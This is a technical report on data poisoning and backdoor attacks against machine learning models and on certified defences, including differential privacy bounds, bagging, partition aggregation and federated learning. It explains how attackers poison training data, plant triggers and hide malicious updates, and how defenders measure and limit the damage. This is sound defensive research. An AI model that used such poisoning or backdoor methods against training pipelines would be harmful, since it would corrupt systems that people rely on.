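Ma and colleagues also tried to find out how much harm an attacker could do in practice. They designed what they believed were the first poisoning attacks for differentially private learners. Each attack selected k training items, then altered them by gradient descent to lower an estimate of J. It did not add or delete items, and it kept the altered features and labels within the range that private learners normally require.

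The attacks targeted two simple learners: logistic regression, which sorts items into two classes, and ridge regression, which predicts a number. Both find the parameters that minimise a total loss plus a penalty on large parameters. Ma and colleagues made them private in two ways. Objective perturbation adds a random term to the function that training minimises, and output perturbation adds noise to the parameters after ordinary training.

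A small test with 21 points on a line illustrated the attack. The learner had to tell positive numbers from negative ones, with ε = 0.1, and the attacker could alter every point. The attack moved the points of each class to the other side of zero, so the learner classified positive numbers as negative and negative numbers as positive.

The main synthetic dataset had 317 points scattered over a disc, with a diagonal line separating the classes. The learner was logistic regression with objective perturbation and ε = 0.1. The attacker's goals referred to a second set of 317 points with a vertical line as the boundary. For label targeting, the attacker wanted a model that classified this second set correctly, and for label aversion a model that got it wrong. The target for the parameter attack was the model that ordinary logistic regression learns from the second set, (2.6, 0). Ma and colleagues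 estimated J by training the private learner a thousand times or more with fresh noise and averaging the costs. These were the results:

| Attacker's goal | Expected cost, 10 items altered | Expected cost, all 317 altered |
|---|---|---|
| Label aversion | −0.60 | −1.79 |
| Label targeting | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Parameter targeting | 3.43 | 1.20 |

In further runs with 20 to 100 altered items, the cost for all three goals fell as the number of altered items rose. Ma and colleagues concluded that altering 10 items was not enough to reduce the cost significantly.

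The noise accounts for much of the parameter-targeting cost. An expected squared distance equals the squared distance from the average model to the target plus the variance of the models around their average. When Ma and colleagues trained the private learner on the second set, the expected cost was 2.12, even though training on the same data without noise produces the target model exactly. A cost of 2.12 corresponds to a typical distance of about 2.1 from a target only 2.6 long. The attack's own data gave a lower cost of 1.08 in that comparison. Part of the protection at ε = 0.1 therefore comes from the learner being too noisy to follow any dataset of this size closely, whether clean or poisoned.

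Two real datasets came from a public collection at the University of California, Irvine (UCI). One has six measurements for each of 310 orthopaedic patients, which the learner used to predict whether a patient's spine was abnormal. Ma and colleagues picked an abnormal patient, found the ten most similar abnormal patients, and set the attacker the goal of having all ten classified as normal. At ε = 0.1, the attack brought the expected cost below ln 2, or about 0.69, for both kinds of noise. They counted this as success because a model that classifies all ten as normal must have a cost below ln 2. But the expected cost is an average, so it can be below that threshold even if some of the ten patients are still classified correctly or some training runs fail to produce the result the attacker wants.

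The other dataset has eleven measurements and a quality score for each of 1,598 red wines. Ma and colleagues rescaled the scores to lie between −1 and 1. The attacker wanted private ridge regression to give one of the worst wines the top score. At ε = 1, altering 100 wines, or 6.3% of the data, reduced the attacker's cost considerably under both kinds of noise. The theorem offers no useful protection at that setting, because its factor for 100 changes is e^(−100), or about 4 × 10^(−44).

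Finally, Ma and colleagues reused the 317 points, fixed the number of altered items at 100 and raised ε from 0.1 to 0.5. The cost fell towards the theoretical limit as ε grew, so weaker privacy made the attack easier. (Both versions of the paper mistakenly describe weaker privacy here as a smaller ε.) The result is only modest evidence about the formula. With 100 changes, the limit for a non-negative cost is already below 0.005% of J(D) at ε = 0.1, so approaching the limit is little different from approaching zero. A larger ε also means less noise, which can lower a squared-distance cost even without poisoning, because the variance shrinks.

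### Why the attacks fall short of the bound

In every experiment, the attacks reduced the cost much less than the theorem allows. With all 317 points altered and ε = 0.1, the lower bound on a non-negative cost is e^(−31.7) · J(D), or about 2 × 10^(−14) of the clean cost. The label-targeting attack reduced the cost only to 0.32. In the conference version, Ma and colleagues wrote that differential privacy seems to be "a substantially stronger defense in practice than in theory".

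They suggested two explanations. The bound may be loose for these learners, because its proof uses only the privacy guarantee and nothing about how the learner works. Or the attacks may be weak, and a better attacker could get closer to the bound. They left the question to future work.

The search for an attack was incomplete. There are more than 10^18 ways to choose 10 points out of 317, and the attacks used rules of thumb to pick them. The attacks also never added or deleted items, although the theorem covers attackers who do. But the gap was widest when the attacker could alter every point, which leaves no choice of points to make.

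A short calculation for that case points to the bound. Without noise, logistic regression settles where the pull of the data balances the pull of the penalty. If λ is the weight of the penalty and u_i is the margin by which the model classifies item i correctly, the balance implies

λ‖θ‖² = Σ u_i/(1 + e^(u_i)).

No term in the sum can exceed 0.2785, so with 317 items and λ = 10, as in the experiment, the parameter vector cannot be longer than about 2.97. Ordinary logistic regression trained on the attack's data produced (2.94, 0.01), which points in the right direction and is within about 1% of the maximum length. A model of the maximum length has an average loss of at least about 0.25 on the second set of points. Noise makes the model longer in some training runs, so 0.25 is not a strict limit on J, but it is far closer to the attack's 0.32 than the bound of 2 × 10^(−14) is. For this goal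 and this learner, the attack was close to the best possible, and almost all of the gap between its result and the bound arose because the bound is loose.

However, the bound cannot be improved for private learners in general. Suppose a crude learner outputs a single number, the count of spam reports containing "refinance" plus noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. This is ε-differentially private for adding or deleting a report. If the clean count is 40, let C be 1 when the noisy count is at least 40 and 0 otherwise, so that J(D) = 0.5. A spammer who gets k of these reports withdrawn lowers the count to 40 − k. The cost is then 1 only if the noise is at least k, which has probability 0.5 · e^(−kε). With ε = 0.1, seven withdrawals lower the expected cost from 0.5 to 0.248, the lowest value the theorem allows.

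Each withdrawn report moves this learner's output by the same amount in the same direction. In logistic regression, an item changes the parameters less when the model already fits it well, so the hundredth poisoned item may have much less effect than the first. A proof that uses only ε has to assume that every item has the largest effect ε allows. A tighter bound requires more information about the learner.

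The theorem can also be used in reverse to test privacy. If altering k items multiplies or divides the expected cost by τ, then the learner's true ε is at least (ln τ)/k. The poisoned datasets with 10 and with 317 altered points differ in at most 317 items, and the label-aversion cost differed between them by a factor of about three. This proves only that ε is at least 0.0034, while the learner's guaranteed upper bound was 0.1. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, credited Ma and colleagues with the link between privacy and poisoning. They designed new poisoning attacks to test whether DP-SGD is more private in practice than the best available analysis guarantees.

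Later researchers have narrowed the gap by improving the proof. According to Rose and Oprea, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended the 2019 results from a model's overall accuracy to individual predictions, and gave a sharper analysis of what happens when several items change at once under random batches and Gaussian noise.

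## 2020 to 2023: certificates for single predictions

The 2019 theorem can limit the chance that training produces a filter that lets a given fraudulent message through, but the filter the mail service trains may still deliver it. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) objected in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* that earlier certificates gave no guarantee for any particular test input. They had in mind classifiers that help decide who gets a loan or parole, where an applicant can't tell from a guarantee that covers most applicants whether it covers her.

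Researchers proposed a separate certificate for each prediction, which holds even if the attacker chooses a different poisoned dataset for each test input. They usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and certifies against at least k changes to the training data.

### A vote share is an expected cost

If the cost is 1 when the trained model gives a message the label c and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of c. When the defender trains many models and lets them vote, this probability is also c's expected share of the votes, so any bound on the expected cost also bounds that share. If the leading label's lowest possible share exceeds every other label's highest possible share, no permitted attack can change the winner.

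Suppose training has ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, and 90% of runs on clean data produce a filter that blocks a message. After k changes to the training data, the share of filters that let the message through is at most e^(0.1k) × 10%. This bound is 49.5% for 16 changes and 54.7% for 17, so the verdict "block" is certified for up to 16 changes.

The certificate applies to the most probable label, so a single trained filter is no longer enough. The defender has to identify that label, usually by training hundreds of models.

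### Noise in the training labels

Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over a model's predictions on noisy copies of an input, began as a defence for trained models. Rosenfeld and colleagues applied it to the training data by treating training and prediction as one function of the dataset. In their main example, the attacker can flip training labels but cannot alter the items. The defender flips each training label with probability q, trains a two-class classifier on the result and records its prediction for the test input. The final prediction is the label this procedure is most likely to produce.

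If two training sets differ in k labels, their noisy versions still overlap. Rosenfeld and colleagues measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become easier to tell apart. Here it equals k(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q). By an earlier general result, a label with vote share p keeps its majority if the divergence is at most −½ ln(4p(1 − p)). The prediction is therefore safe if

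k ≤ −ln(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q)].

If 99% of the votes agree, the formula certifies no flips at q = 0.1 but 19 at q = 0.4. However, the noise at q = 0.4 makes the classifiers worse and splits the vote. If only 60% of the votes agree, the formula certifies no flips at q = 0.4 either.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided training thousands of classifiers by using least-squares regression, whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. They could then calculate a lower bound on p with a Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that a sum of independent random terms is far from its average. The method is based on random noise, but it draws no random samples, so its certificate cannot fail by chance.

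The calculation can also establish vote shares too close to 1 for sampling to confirm. On Dogfish, with 1,800 training images, Rosenfeld and colleagues used q = 0.0001. By the formula above, certifying 23 flips at that noise level requires the losing label's probability to be below about 10^(−184). Sampling 1,000 classifiers that all agreed would show only that p is above about 99.3%, with 99.9% confidence.

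At 23 flips, the certified accuracy on Dogfish was 81.3%, while simple attacks with at most 23 flips could change over 99% of an undefended network's predictions. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, half the test images had correct predictions certified against 175 flips. These classifiers used features from networks trained separately, without the labels under attack, and the guarantee holds only if the attacker hasn't tampered with the features.

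Adding noise to the images themselves worked much less well. Weber and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every training image but could certify only a tiny total distortion. Levine and Feizi pointed out that the largest certificate for MNIST-1-7 was equivalent to two pixels across all 13,007 training images.

### Bagging

Bagging is an old way to make classifiers more accurate. The defender draws m items at random from the n training items, with replacement, trains a model on them, and repeats this many times. The models then vote. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved that bagging already resists poisoning, whatever learning algorithm the defender uses.

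Suppose the attacker replaces k items. A random subsample misses all of them with probability (1 − k/n)^m, and a model trained on such a subsample is the same as it would have been without the attack. In the worst case, every other model switches from the leading label to the runner-up. If their vote shares on clean data are p₁ and p₂, the leader is safe as long as

p₁ − p₂ > 2[1 − (1 − k/n)^m].

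Suppose the mail service sorts messages into three folders, has 10,000 training reports and trains each model on 100 of them. If 70% of models would choose one folder for a message and 20% another, the certificate guarantees that replacing up to 28 reports won't change the prediction. Jia and colleagues proved that no larger certificate is possible without further assumptions about the learning algorithm.

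The defender cannot train a model on every possible subsample, so the exact shares are unknown. Jia and colleagues trained N models and calculated a lower confidence limit for p₁ and an upper one for p₂. If the limits overlap, the classifier abstains. In the example, with a permitted failure rate of 0.1%, the certificate depends on the number of models:

| Models trained | Votes for the top two folders | Certified replacements |
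|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 and 20 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 700 and 200 | 22 |
| Exact shares known | 70% and 20% | 28 |

Sampling makes the certificates smaller and leaves a small chance that one is wrong. Jia and colleagues divided the permitted failure rate among all 10,000 test images, so that the chance of even one incorrect certificate was at most 0.1%. The guarantee applies to the label that would win a vote among unlimited models. If the vote shares are close after an attack, a vote among 1,000 models can still pick a different label by chance. The random draws must also stay secret, or the attacker could replace the reports that appear in the most subsamples.

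On MNIST, with its full set of 60,000 handwritten training digits, certified accuracy was 91.1% for 100 poisoned items, using 1,000 models trained on 100 items each. On the easier MNIST-1-7, it was 96.95% for 50 poisoned items. Jia and colleagues reported that the 2019 bound of Ma and colleagues, with ε = 0.3, gave a certified accuracy of zero on MNIST-1-7. This is unsurprising, since the cost ratio for 50 changes at that ε is e^(−15), or about 3 × 10^(−7).

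The proof of the bagging certificate treats every model trained on a poisoned item as compromised, even if the item was barely altered. In 2026, Rose and Oprea combined bagging with noise to account for how much each item can change. They considered a backdoor attack on MNIST-1-7 that could change each image only by a limited amount. Gaussian noise without bagging gave no certified accuracy when more than 0.5% of the data was poisoned, while the combination kept certified accuracy above 45% with 2% poisoned. But the advantage over plain bagging depended on tight limits. On the full MNIST, doubling the permitted change to each image removed nearly all of that advantage.

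### Partition aggregation

Levine and Feizi replaced the random subsamples with fixed, disjoint parts of the training set. A hash function, which turns an item's content into a number, assigns each item to one part. For images, they used the sum of the pixel values as this number. The defender trains one model on each part, and the models vote on every test input.

The assignment must depend only on the report itself. If the service put the first 100 reports in one part and the next 100 in another, a spammer could insert one report at the start and change every part, because a report would shift across each boundary. With a hash, inserting or deleting one report changes only one part, and therefore one model and at most one vote.

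Let V₁ be the number of votes for the leading label and V₂ the number for the runner-up. An attacker who makes k changes can affect at most k models. The worst they can do is move k votes from the leader to the runner-up, leaving V₁ − k against V₂ + k. The leader still wins outright if V₁ − k > V₂ + k, or V₁ − V₂ > 2k. Votes are whole numbers, so the condition is

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1.

With 100 models and votes of 70 to 20, the difference is 50 and the largest k that satisfies the condition is 24. A 25th change could produce a tie at 45 votes each, and the leader would then win only if the tie-breaking rule favoured it. Each altered report counts as two changes, so the certificate covers 12 altered reports. Bagging with the same number of models and votes covered only 8.

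This certificate has no failure rate because there are no vote shares to estimate. Levine and Feizi made training deterministic by sorting the items in each part and fixing the random seed. The guarantee holds without the defender keeping the seed or anything else secret. One can also read the vote as a random choice of model, which makes it another expected cost.

The difficulty is that each model sees so little data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of 39,209 German traffic-sign images:

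| Dataset | Models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Using more models raises the largest possible certificate, which is about half the number of models. But once the individual models become too inaccurate, their votes spread across more classes and the certificates shrink. Nine changes are less than 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and the defender loses a lot of accuracy to certify even that many.

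Certificates were much larger when the attacker could only flip labels. Every model can then learn from all the images and needs labels only for its own part. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version labelled 89% of test images correctly and certified half of them for 392 flips, compared with 175 for Rosenfeld and colleagues.

Partition aggregation also covers backdoor attacks if the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes. Later methods gave larger certificates than partition aggregation. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each training item in several models instead of one, and *Run-Off Election* (2023) improves on both partition aggregation and finite aggregation. Researchers have since adapted partition aggregation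 to generated text.

### Certificates from private training

In *Enhancing the Antidote*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023) returned to differential privacy and used it to certify single predictions. They trained many models with a variant of DP-SGD and took a vote. As with bagging, they estimated the vote shares by sampling, with a permitted failure rate of 0.1%. They then looked for the largest k at which the leading class's lowest possible share stayed above the runner-up class's highest.

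With the 2019 cost ratio and δ = 0, this condition is e^(−kε) p₁ > e^(kε) p₂, or k < ln(p₁/p₂)/(2ε). For shares of 70% and 20% and ε = 0.1, it certifies only 6 changes. Liu and colleagues got larger certificates by measuring privacy with the Rényi divergence. For distributions P and Q and an order α above 1, it is

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α],

where P/Q is the ratio of the probabilities that P and Q give to an outcome, and the average is over outcomes drawn from Q. If this divergence is at most ρ for the models trained on D and D′, in either order, then every set S of models satisfies

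Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] ≤ (e^ρ · Pr[M(D) ∈ S])^((α−1)/α).

For example, suppose a label has a 10% share on clean data. With α = 10 and ρ = 0.5, an attack can raise it to at most 19.7%. The limit has no added δ, and the defender can try many values of α and keep the one that gives the best limit. The same inequality holds for average scores between 0 and 1, so each model can output confidence scores instead of a single vote.

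The other change was to group privacy. Liu and colleagues calculated how often changed items enter a training batch, instead of applying the guarantee for one item k times. If each item enters with probability q, at least one of k changed items enters with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. For batches of 128 from 60,000 items and k = 80, this is about 16%. They put this probability into the standard formula for one item, which treats a batch with several changed items as if it had only one. Because of this error, which researchers corrected in 2026, the certificates reported in 2023 may be too large.

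Liu and colleagues trained 1,000 models on MNIST and 1,000 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. For CIFAR-10 they trained 500 models, each on 10,000 images. They compared their certificates with those from bagging, partition aggregation and the 2019 bound, using the same network design for all of them. On Fashion-MNIST, their certified accuracy for 80 insertions or deletions was 52.21%, while no earlier method exceeded 27.23%. The median certificate was 56% larger than with bagging, and the largest was 130% larger. On CIFAR-10, using average scores instead of votes made the largest certificate twice as large as that of the earlier methods. Scores helped most on images that were very easy for the models to classify, and votes worked better on moderately easy ones.

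These margins depend on the 2023 group-privacy formula, so they are weak evidence that private training beats bagging. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* has since derived tight guarantees for DP-SGD and reported improvements over the 2023 method.

### The lethal dose conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjectured a limit on how much poisoning any defence can withstand. If the best possible learner needs m clean items to label a given input accurately, the limit for a training set of n items is a constant multiple of n/m poisoned items. For example, if a message takes 100 clean reports to classify and the service has 10,000, the limit is on the order of 100 poisoned reports. The conjecture doesn't specify the constant.

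Intuitively, once about one item in m is poisoned, a sample large enough to learn from will usually contain poison. Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for some simple problems, including one where each class is a round Gaussian cloud of points and one where the learner can only memorise. In the Gaussian case, the attacker makes the data look as if they came from a slightly different but equally plausible distribution, for which another label is correct. No learner can then label the input correctly under both distributions.

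If the conjecture holds in general, partition aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. The defender can split the data into about n/m parts, each just large enough to train a decent model, and the certificate grows in proportion to the number of parts. Larger certificates would then have to come mainly from learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues tried this by training the models on more varied distortions of each image. The models reached the same accuracy with half the data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third of it on the traffic signs. Splitting the data into more parts then roughly doubled the certificates on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled them on the traffic signs, with similar accuracy.

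The limit applies to attacks on one chosen input. Suya and colleagues argued that it may overstate the power of untargeted attacks, because the poisoned items that change one prediction may not change another, and the attacker has to fit them all into the same training set. Ordinary training can also fail well below the limit. The conjectured limit rises with the size of the training set, but the number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed stayed about the same as the training set grew.

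## 2022 to 2023: two certification criteria side by side in federated learning

The certificates described so far assume that the defender holds all the training data, but in federated learning the data stay with the users. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) dates the method to 2016 and reports that Google has used it on Android phones to train models that predict the next word or suggest emoji. Other groups have used it to train models on records held by separate hospitals or banks.

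Federated learning trains a model in rounds. In each round, a central server sends the current model to randomly selected users. Each user's device trains the model on local data and returns an update, the resulting change in the parameters. The server averages the updates and applies the average to the model. A mail service could train its spam filter this way without seeing any messages, but it could not inspect the messages for poison either, and a malicious user could return any update.

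In a paper posted in 2022 and published in 2023, Xie and colleagues studied what differential privacy guarantees against users who try to poison a federated model. For the same differentially private models, they proved both a certificate for single predictions and a bound on the attacker's expected cost.

### Protecting a user or a single item

Item-level privacy limits the effect of one training item, while user-level privacy limits the effect of everything one user contributes. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a specialised hospital whose records resemble one another. Noise that hides any single record may still leave the hospital's overall pattern visible.

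The distinction between item-level and user-level privacy also matters for poisoning. Suppose a spammer controls one account with 250 messages. With item-level ε = 0.1, group privacy gives the whole account ε = 250 × 0.1 = 25. The guarantee then allows a factor of e^25, or about 7 × 10^10, which is too large to be useful. With user-level ε = 0.1, the factor is 1.105 however many messages the account holds.

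To get user-level privacy, the server clips each user's update to length S and adds noise to the sum, as DP-SGD does with the gradients of individual items. In an attack called model replacement, a malicious user multiplies an update by a factor such as 50 to overwhelm the honest ones. The extra length has no effect because the server clips the update after it arrives. Malicious users can also coordinate and react to each new model, but they cannot predict the noise because the server draws new noise in every round. The guarantee for one user therefore holds whatever that user does, and group privacy extends it to k users.

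The privacy calculation uses S as the most that one user can change the sum, which is correct when a user joins or leaves. But Xie and colleagues compare user sets of equal size, in which a malicious user replaces an honest one. As with items, a replacement can change the sum by 2S. If each corrupted user therefore counts as two changes, the numbers of corrupted users that Xie and colleagues certified should be halved.

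### How many malicious users a prediction can withstand

A trained classifier gives each class a confidence between 0 and 1, and the confidences add up to 1. Let F_c be the average confidence in class c over the randomness of training on clean data. The certified prediction is class A, which has the highest average, and the runner-up is class B.

An average confidence is an expected cost with a maximum of 1, so the integral argument from 2019 applies to it. After k users turn malicious, A's average is at least (F_A − δ_k)/e^(kε) and B's is at most e^(kε) · F_B + δ_k, where δ_k = δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) is the added term from group privacy. A stays ahead if its lowest possible average exceeds B's highest:

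F_A > e^(2kε) · F_B + (1 + e^(kε)) · δ_k.

For one malicious user, this is F_A > e^(2ε) · F_B + (1 + e^ε) · δ. To solve for k in general, note that (1 + e^(kε))(e^(kε) − 1) = e^(2kε) − 1. Multiplying the condition by e^ε − 1 and collecting the terms in e^(2kε) gives

e^(2kε) < [F_A(e^ε − 1) + δ] / [F_B(e^ε − 1) + δ].

The prediction is therefore the same for every k below

K = (1/(2ε)) · ln([F_A(e^ε − 1) + δ] / [F_B(e^ε − 1) + δ]).

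Suppose the spam filter has ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.0029, and its average confidence is 90% that a message is spam and 10% that it is legitimate. The fraction is about 8.5 and K is 2.7, so two malicious users cannot change the classification. With confidences of 99% and 1%, K rises to 5.2. Complete certainty would raise it only to 6.4, because δ allows the attacker to create some confidence in a class that had none.

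Halving ε to 0.2 would raise K from 2.7 to 5.2 if the confidences stayed at 90% and 10%. But a smaller ε requires more noise. If the noise changed the confidences to 65% and 35%, K would fall to 1.5, and the prediction would withstand only one malicious user.

### "Attack inefficacy" and its two-sided bound

The published paper calls the expected attack cost "attack inefficacy", because a high value means the attack works badly. The costs for backdoor and label-flipping attacks are both label-targeting costs of the 2019 kind, and both assign the attacker's target class to every listed input. The inputs carry the trigger in a backdoor attack and are unaltered in a label-flipping attack.

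If C always lies between 0 and C̄, the bound is

e^(−kε) · J(D) − δC̄(1 − e^(−kε))/(e^ε − 1) ≤ J(D′) ≤ e^(kε) · J(D) + δC̄(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1),

with 0 and C̄ as the outer limits. The left side is the 2019 bound, with users in place of items. Exchanging D and D′ in the proof gives the right side.

With ε = 0.4, δ = 0.0029, C̄ = 1 and J(D) = 0.5, one malicious user can move the expected cost no lower than 0.333 and no higher than 0.749. For three users, the lower limit is 0.146 and the upper limit is 1, which is already the maximum possible cost.

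Xie and colleagues misleadingly describe the upper bound as the minimum impact of k attackers. The bound is never below J(D), so an attack that has no effect satisfies it, as does one that raises the attacker's cost. It therefore doesn't guarantee that any attack will succeed. The bound is useful against an attacker who wants to raise C. If C is the filter's loss on honest mail, for example, it limits the damage from an untargeted attack. It is the 2019 lower bound applied to −C.

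### The measured conflict between privacy and certified prediction

The main experiments used three two-class tasks: telling handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST, airplanes from birds in CIFAR-10, and positive from negative tweets. Each Twitter account was one user, while the images were divided at random among simulated users. Xie and colleagues tried seven or eight privacy levels per task. At each level, they trained 1,000 models to estimate the average confidences and 100 to estimate a cost. Training lasted only one to three rounds in the tests of certified prediction, and the CIFAR-10 model started from a model trained without privacy on a related image collection.

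| Task | Users (per round) | Accuracy without noise | ε that certified the most users | Accuracy near that ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 200 (20) | 99.66% | 0.63 | 97.42% |
| CIFAR-10 | 200 (40) | 81.90% | 0.15 | 64.36% |
| Tweets | 805 (10) | 64.33% | 0.22 | about 55% |

For tweets, the setting that certified against the largest number of malicious users produced a classifier only slightly better than guessing, which is right about half the time on a balanced two-class task. On MNIST, the loss of accuracy was small.

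As privacy was strengthened by lowering ε, the guaranteed attack cost kept rising, but the number of malicious users that a prediction could withstand rose and then fell. A rough calculation from the MNIST accuracies reproduces both trends. It assumes that the average confidence in the leading class equals the model's accuracy, and the last column ignores δ.

| ε | Accuracy | K | Share of J(D) guaranteed against two users |
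|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 72.79% | 1.7 | 57% |
| 0.42 | 89.15% | 2.5 | 43% |
| 0.63 | 97.42% | 2.8 | 28% |
| 0.87 | 98.86% | 2.5 | 18% |
| 1.85 | 99.59% | 1.5 | 2.5% |
| 6.93 | 99.72% | 0.4 | 0.0001% |

Reducing ε from 6.93 to 0.63 lowers accuracy only slightly, so K rises as ε shrinks. Below 0.63, confidence falls too fast for the smaller ε to compensate. The share of the cost depends only on ε and k, so even a useless model can score well on it.

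The calculation describes a typical image, but the models' confidence varied between images. At ε = 0.63, the largest possible K is 4.5, which fits the maximum of about four users that Xie and colleagues report at that value. Elsewhere in the paper they give a maximum of about five at ε ≈ 0.4, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

The best ε also depended on how the data were spread among users. When users' data differed more, the largest certified number of malicious users fell because the shared model was less accurate. Four ways of clipping updates gave different certificates at the same ε, and none was best on all three tasks. With all ten classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, the certificates were small because keeping reasonable accuracy required a larger ε.

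Better algorithms can ease this conflict only up to a point. Xiang and colleagues proved that, for the hardest collections of user data, every user-level private method has an error term proportional to 1/(ε²h²), where h is the number of honest users. Error here means the expected squared distance from the best parameters. Halving ε quadruples this term, and doubling h cuts it to a quarter. A service with millions of users might therefore reach the same accuracy with a much smaller ε than a simulation with 200 users.

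### Attacks and six other defences

Xie and colleagues tested five kinds of attack. In the backdoor attack, malicious users added a small triangle to a corner of their images and labelled them all as the target class. In a distributed version, each malicious user added only one part of the triangle. Label flipping gave examples of one class the label of the other. Model replacement scaled up the malicious updates, and an optimisation attack calculated harmful updates directly instead of training on poisoned data.

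They compared their method on CIFAR-10 with six defences that have no certificate of this kind: Krum, Multi-Krum, trimmed mean, median, Bulyan and RFA. These defences discard outlying updates or replace the average with a more robust centre. For the private method, they averaged the confidences of 100 models:

| ε | Accuracy, no attack | Certified, 2 malicious users | Certified, 3 | Certified, 5 | Lowest measured accuracy, 10 malicious users |
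|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 85.20% | 48.50% | 21.85% | 0.35% | 82.35% |
| 0.53 | 86.45% | 37.75% | 11.45% | 0% | 84.65% |
| 0.77 | 88.05% | 17.65% | 1.40% | 0% | 85.25% |

With ten malicious users, the stronger of two optimisation attacks reduced the accuracy of the six other defences to between 80.6% and 80.9%, a little below the private method's. Against the scaled backdoor attack, most of the six did slightly better than the private method, while ordinary averaging fell to 51%. Some of the private method's success probably came from averaging 100 models. In another CIFAR-10 experiment with almost the same ε as the last row, single private models had an average accuracy of only 81.27% without an attack.

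The certificates cover far fewer attackers than the method withstood in these tests. With five malicious users, almost nothing is certified, yet accuracy barely changed. As in 2019, weak attacks, loose proofs or both could explain the gap.

The cost bounds were similarly close to the measured costs for a few malicious users and loose for many. Some of this agreement is automatic, since the two are equal when there are no malicious users (k = 0). In one MNIST setting, with ε = 0.43, the factor e^(−kε) guarantees 65% of the clean cost against one malicious user but only 1.3% against ten. Measured costs came closer to the bound when attackers poisoned more of their own data. Scaling the updates by 50 or 100 made little difference, as expected with clipping.

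### Noise added by the users

The item-level version moves the noise to the users' devices. Each user trains with DP-SGD, and the ε for the whole system is the largest of the users' values, because a changed item belongs to only one user. The formulas for K and the cost stay the same, with k now counting items. On MNIST, with ten users and ε ≈ 0.4, the certificates covered at most about 12 poisoned items. Xie and colleagues estimated that user-level training at the same ε covered about 1,250 items, counting 250 for each of five malicious users.

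This version also assumes that malicious users poison only their data and run the private training program as instructed, which an attacker who controls the device need not do. In *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), malicious users replaced the prescribed noise with coordinated noise that hid each poisoned update but cancelled out in the sum. Their backdoors succeeded 90.3% of the time on average against six defences. The attack does not contradict either guarantee, because it breaks the item-level assumption and the user-level version relies on a trusted server to add the noise.

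### From the experiments to deployed systems

As with bagging, sampling error reduces the certificate. With 1,000 models and 99% confidence in each limit, Xie and colleagues subtract 4.8 percentage points from the leading class's average and add the same amount to the runner-up's. In the rough MNIST calculation at ε = 0.63, this lowers K from 2.8 to just under 2, so the prediction withstands one malicious user instead of two.

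Training each of these models uses the private data again. By simple addition, 70 models with ε = 0.145 each have a total ε of about 10. Those 70 models were enough to certify some CIFAR-10 predictions against about four malicious users, at a confidence level of only 80%. The certificate depends on the ε of a single model, so retraining weakens the users' privacy but not the protection against poisoning.

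Xie and colleagues suggest adding other defences to private training, and argue that the certificates would still hold because of post-processing. This is true of a defence that works on the noisy model, but Krum and similar methods work on the individual updates before the server adds noise, so the argument doesn't apply to them. Xiang and colleagues point out that one user can often have a large effect on the output of such methods, which then need more noise for the same privacy.

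These experiments also use values of ε far below those of some deployed models. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* describes a Spanish model for the Gboard phone keyboard, announced in 2022 with ε = 8.9 and δ = 10^(−10). At those values, a suggested word could be certified against a single malicious user only if the model's average confidence in that word were more than 54 million times its confidence in the runner-up.

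## Comparing the criteria: cost ratio, additive bound, attack size and fixed prediction

By 2023, researchers had four criteria for judging a certified defence: the cost ratio, the additive bound, the attack size and the fixed prediction. These can give very different numbers for the same filter and attack. The theorems below come from the works named, and the worked numbers and the steps marked "own derivation" are original to this report.

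### One backdoor under four criteria

Suppose a spammer wants the filter to pass a message containing a secret trigger. On clean data, 1% of training runs produce a filter that lets this message through. Training is differentially private with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, and the spammer can make ten changes. Group privacy then means that these changes can raise or lower any probability by a factor of at most e^(10 × 0.1) = e, or about 2.72.

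In the table, p is the backdoor's success rate on clean data and τ is the factor by which the spammer wants to multiply that rate. R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible costs.

| Criterion | Formula with δ = 0 | Result for the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost ratio, applied to success | J(D′) ≥ e^(kε) · J(D) for C ≤ 0 | Succeeds in at most 2.7% of runs |
| Cost ratio, applied to failure | J(D′) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D) for C ≥ 0 | Succeeds in at most 63.6% of runs |
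| Additive bound | J(D′) differs from J(D) by at most R · tanh(kε/2) | Succeeds in at most 47.2% of runs |
| Attack size | k ≥ (1/ε) · ln τ | A 50% success rate takes at least 40 changes |
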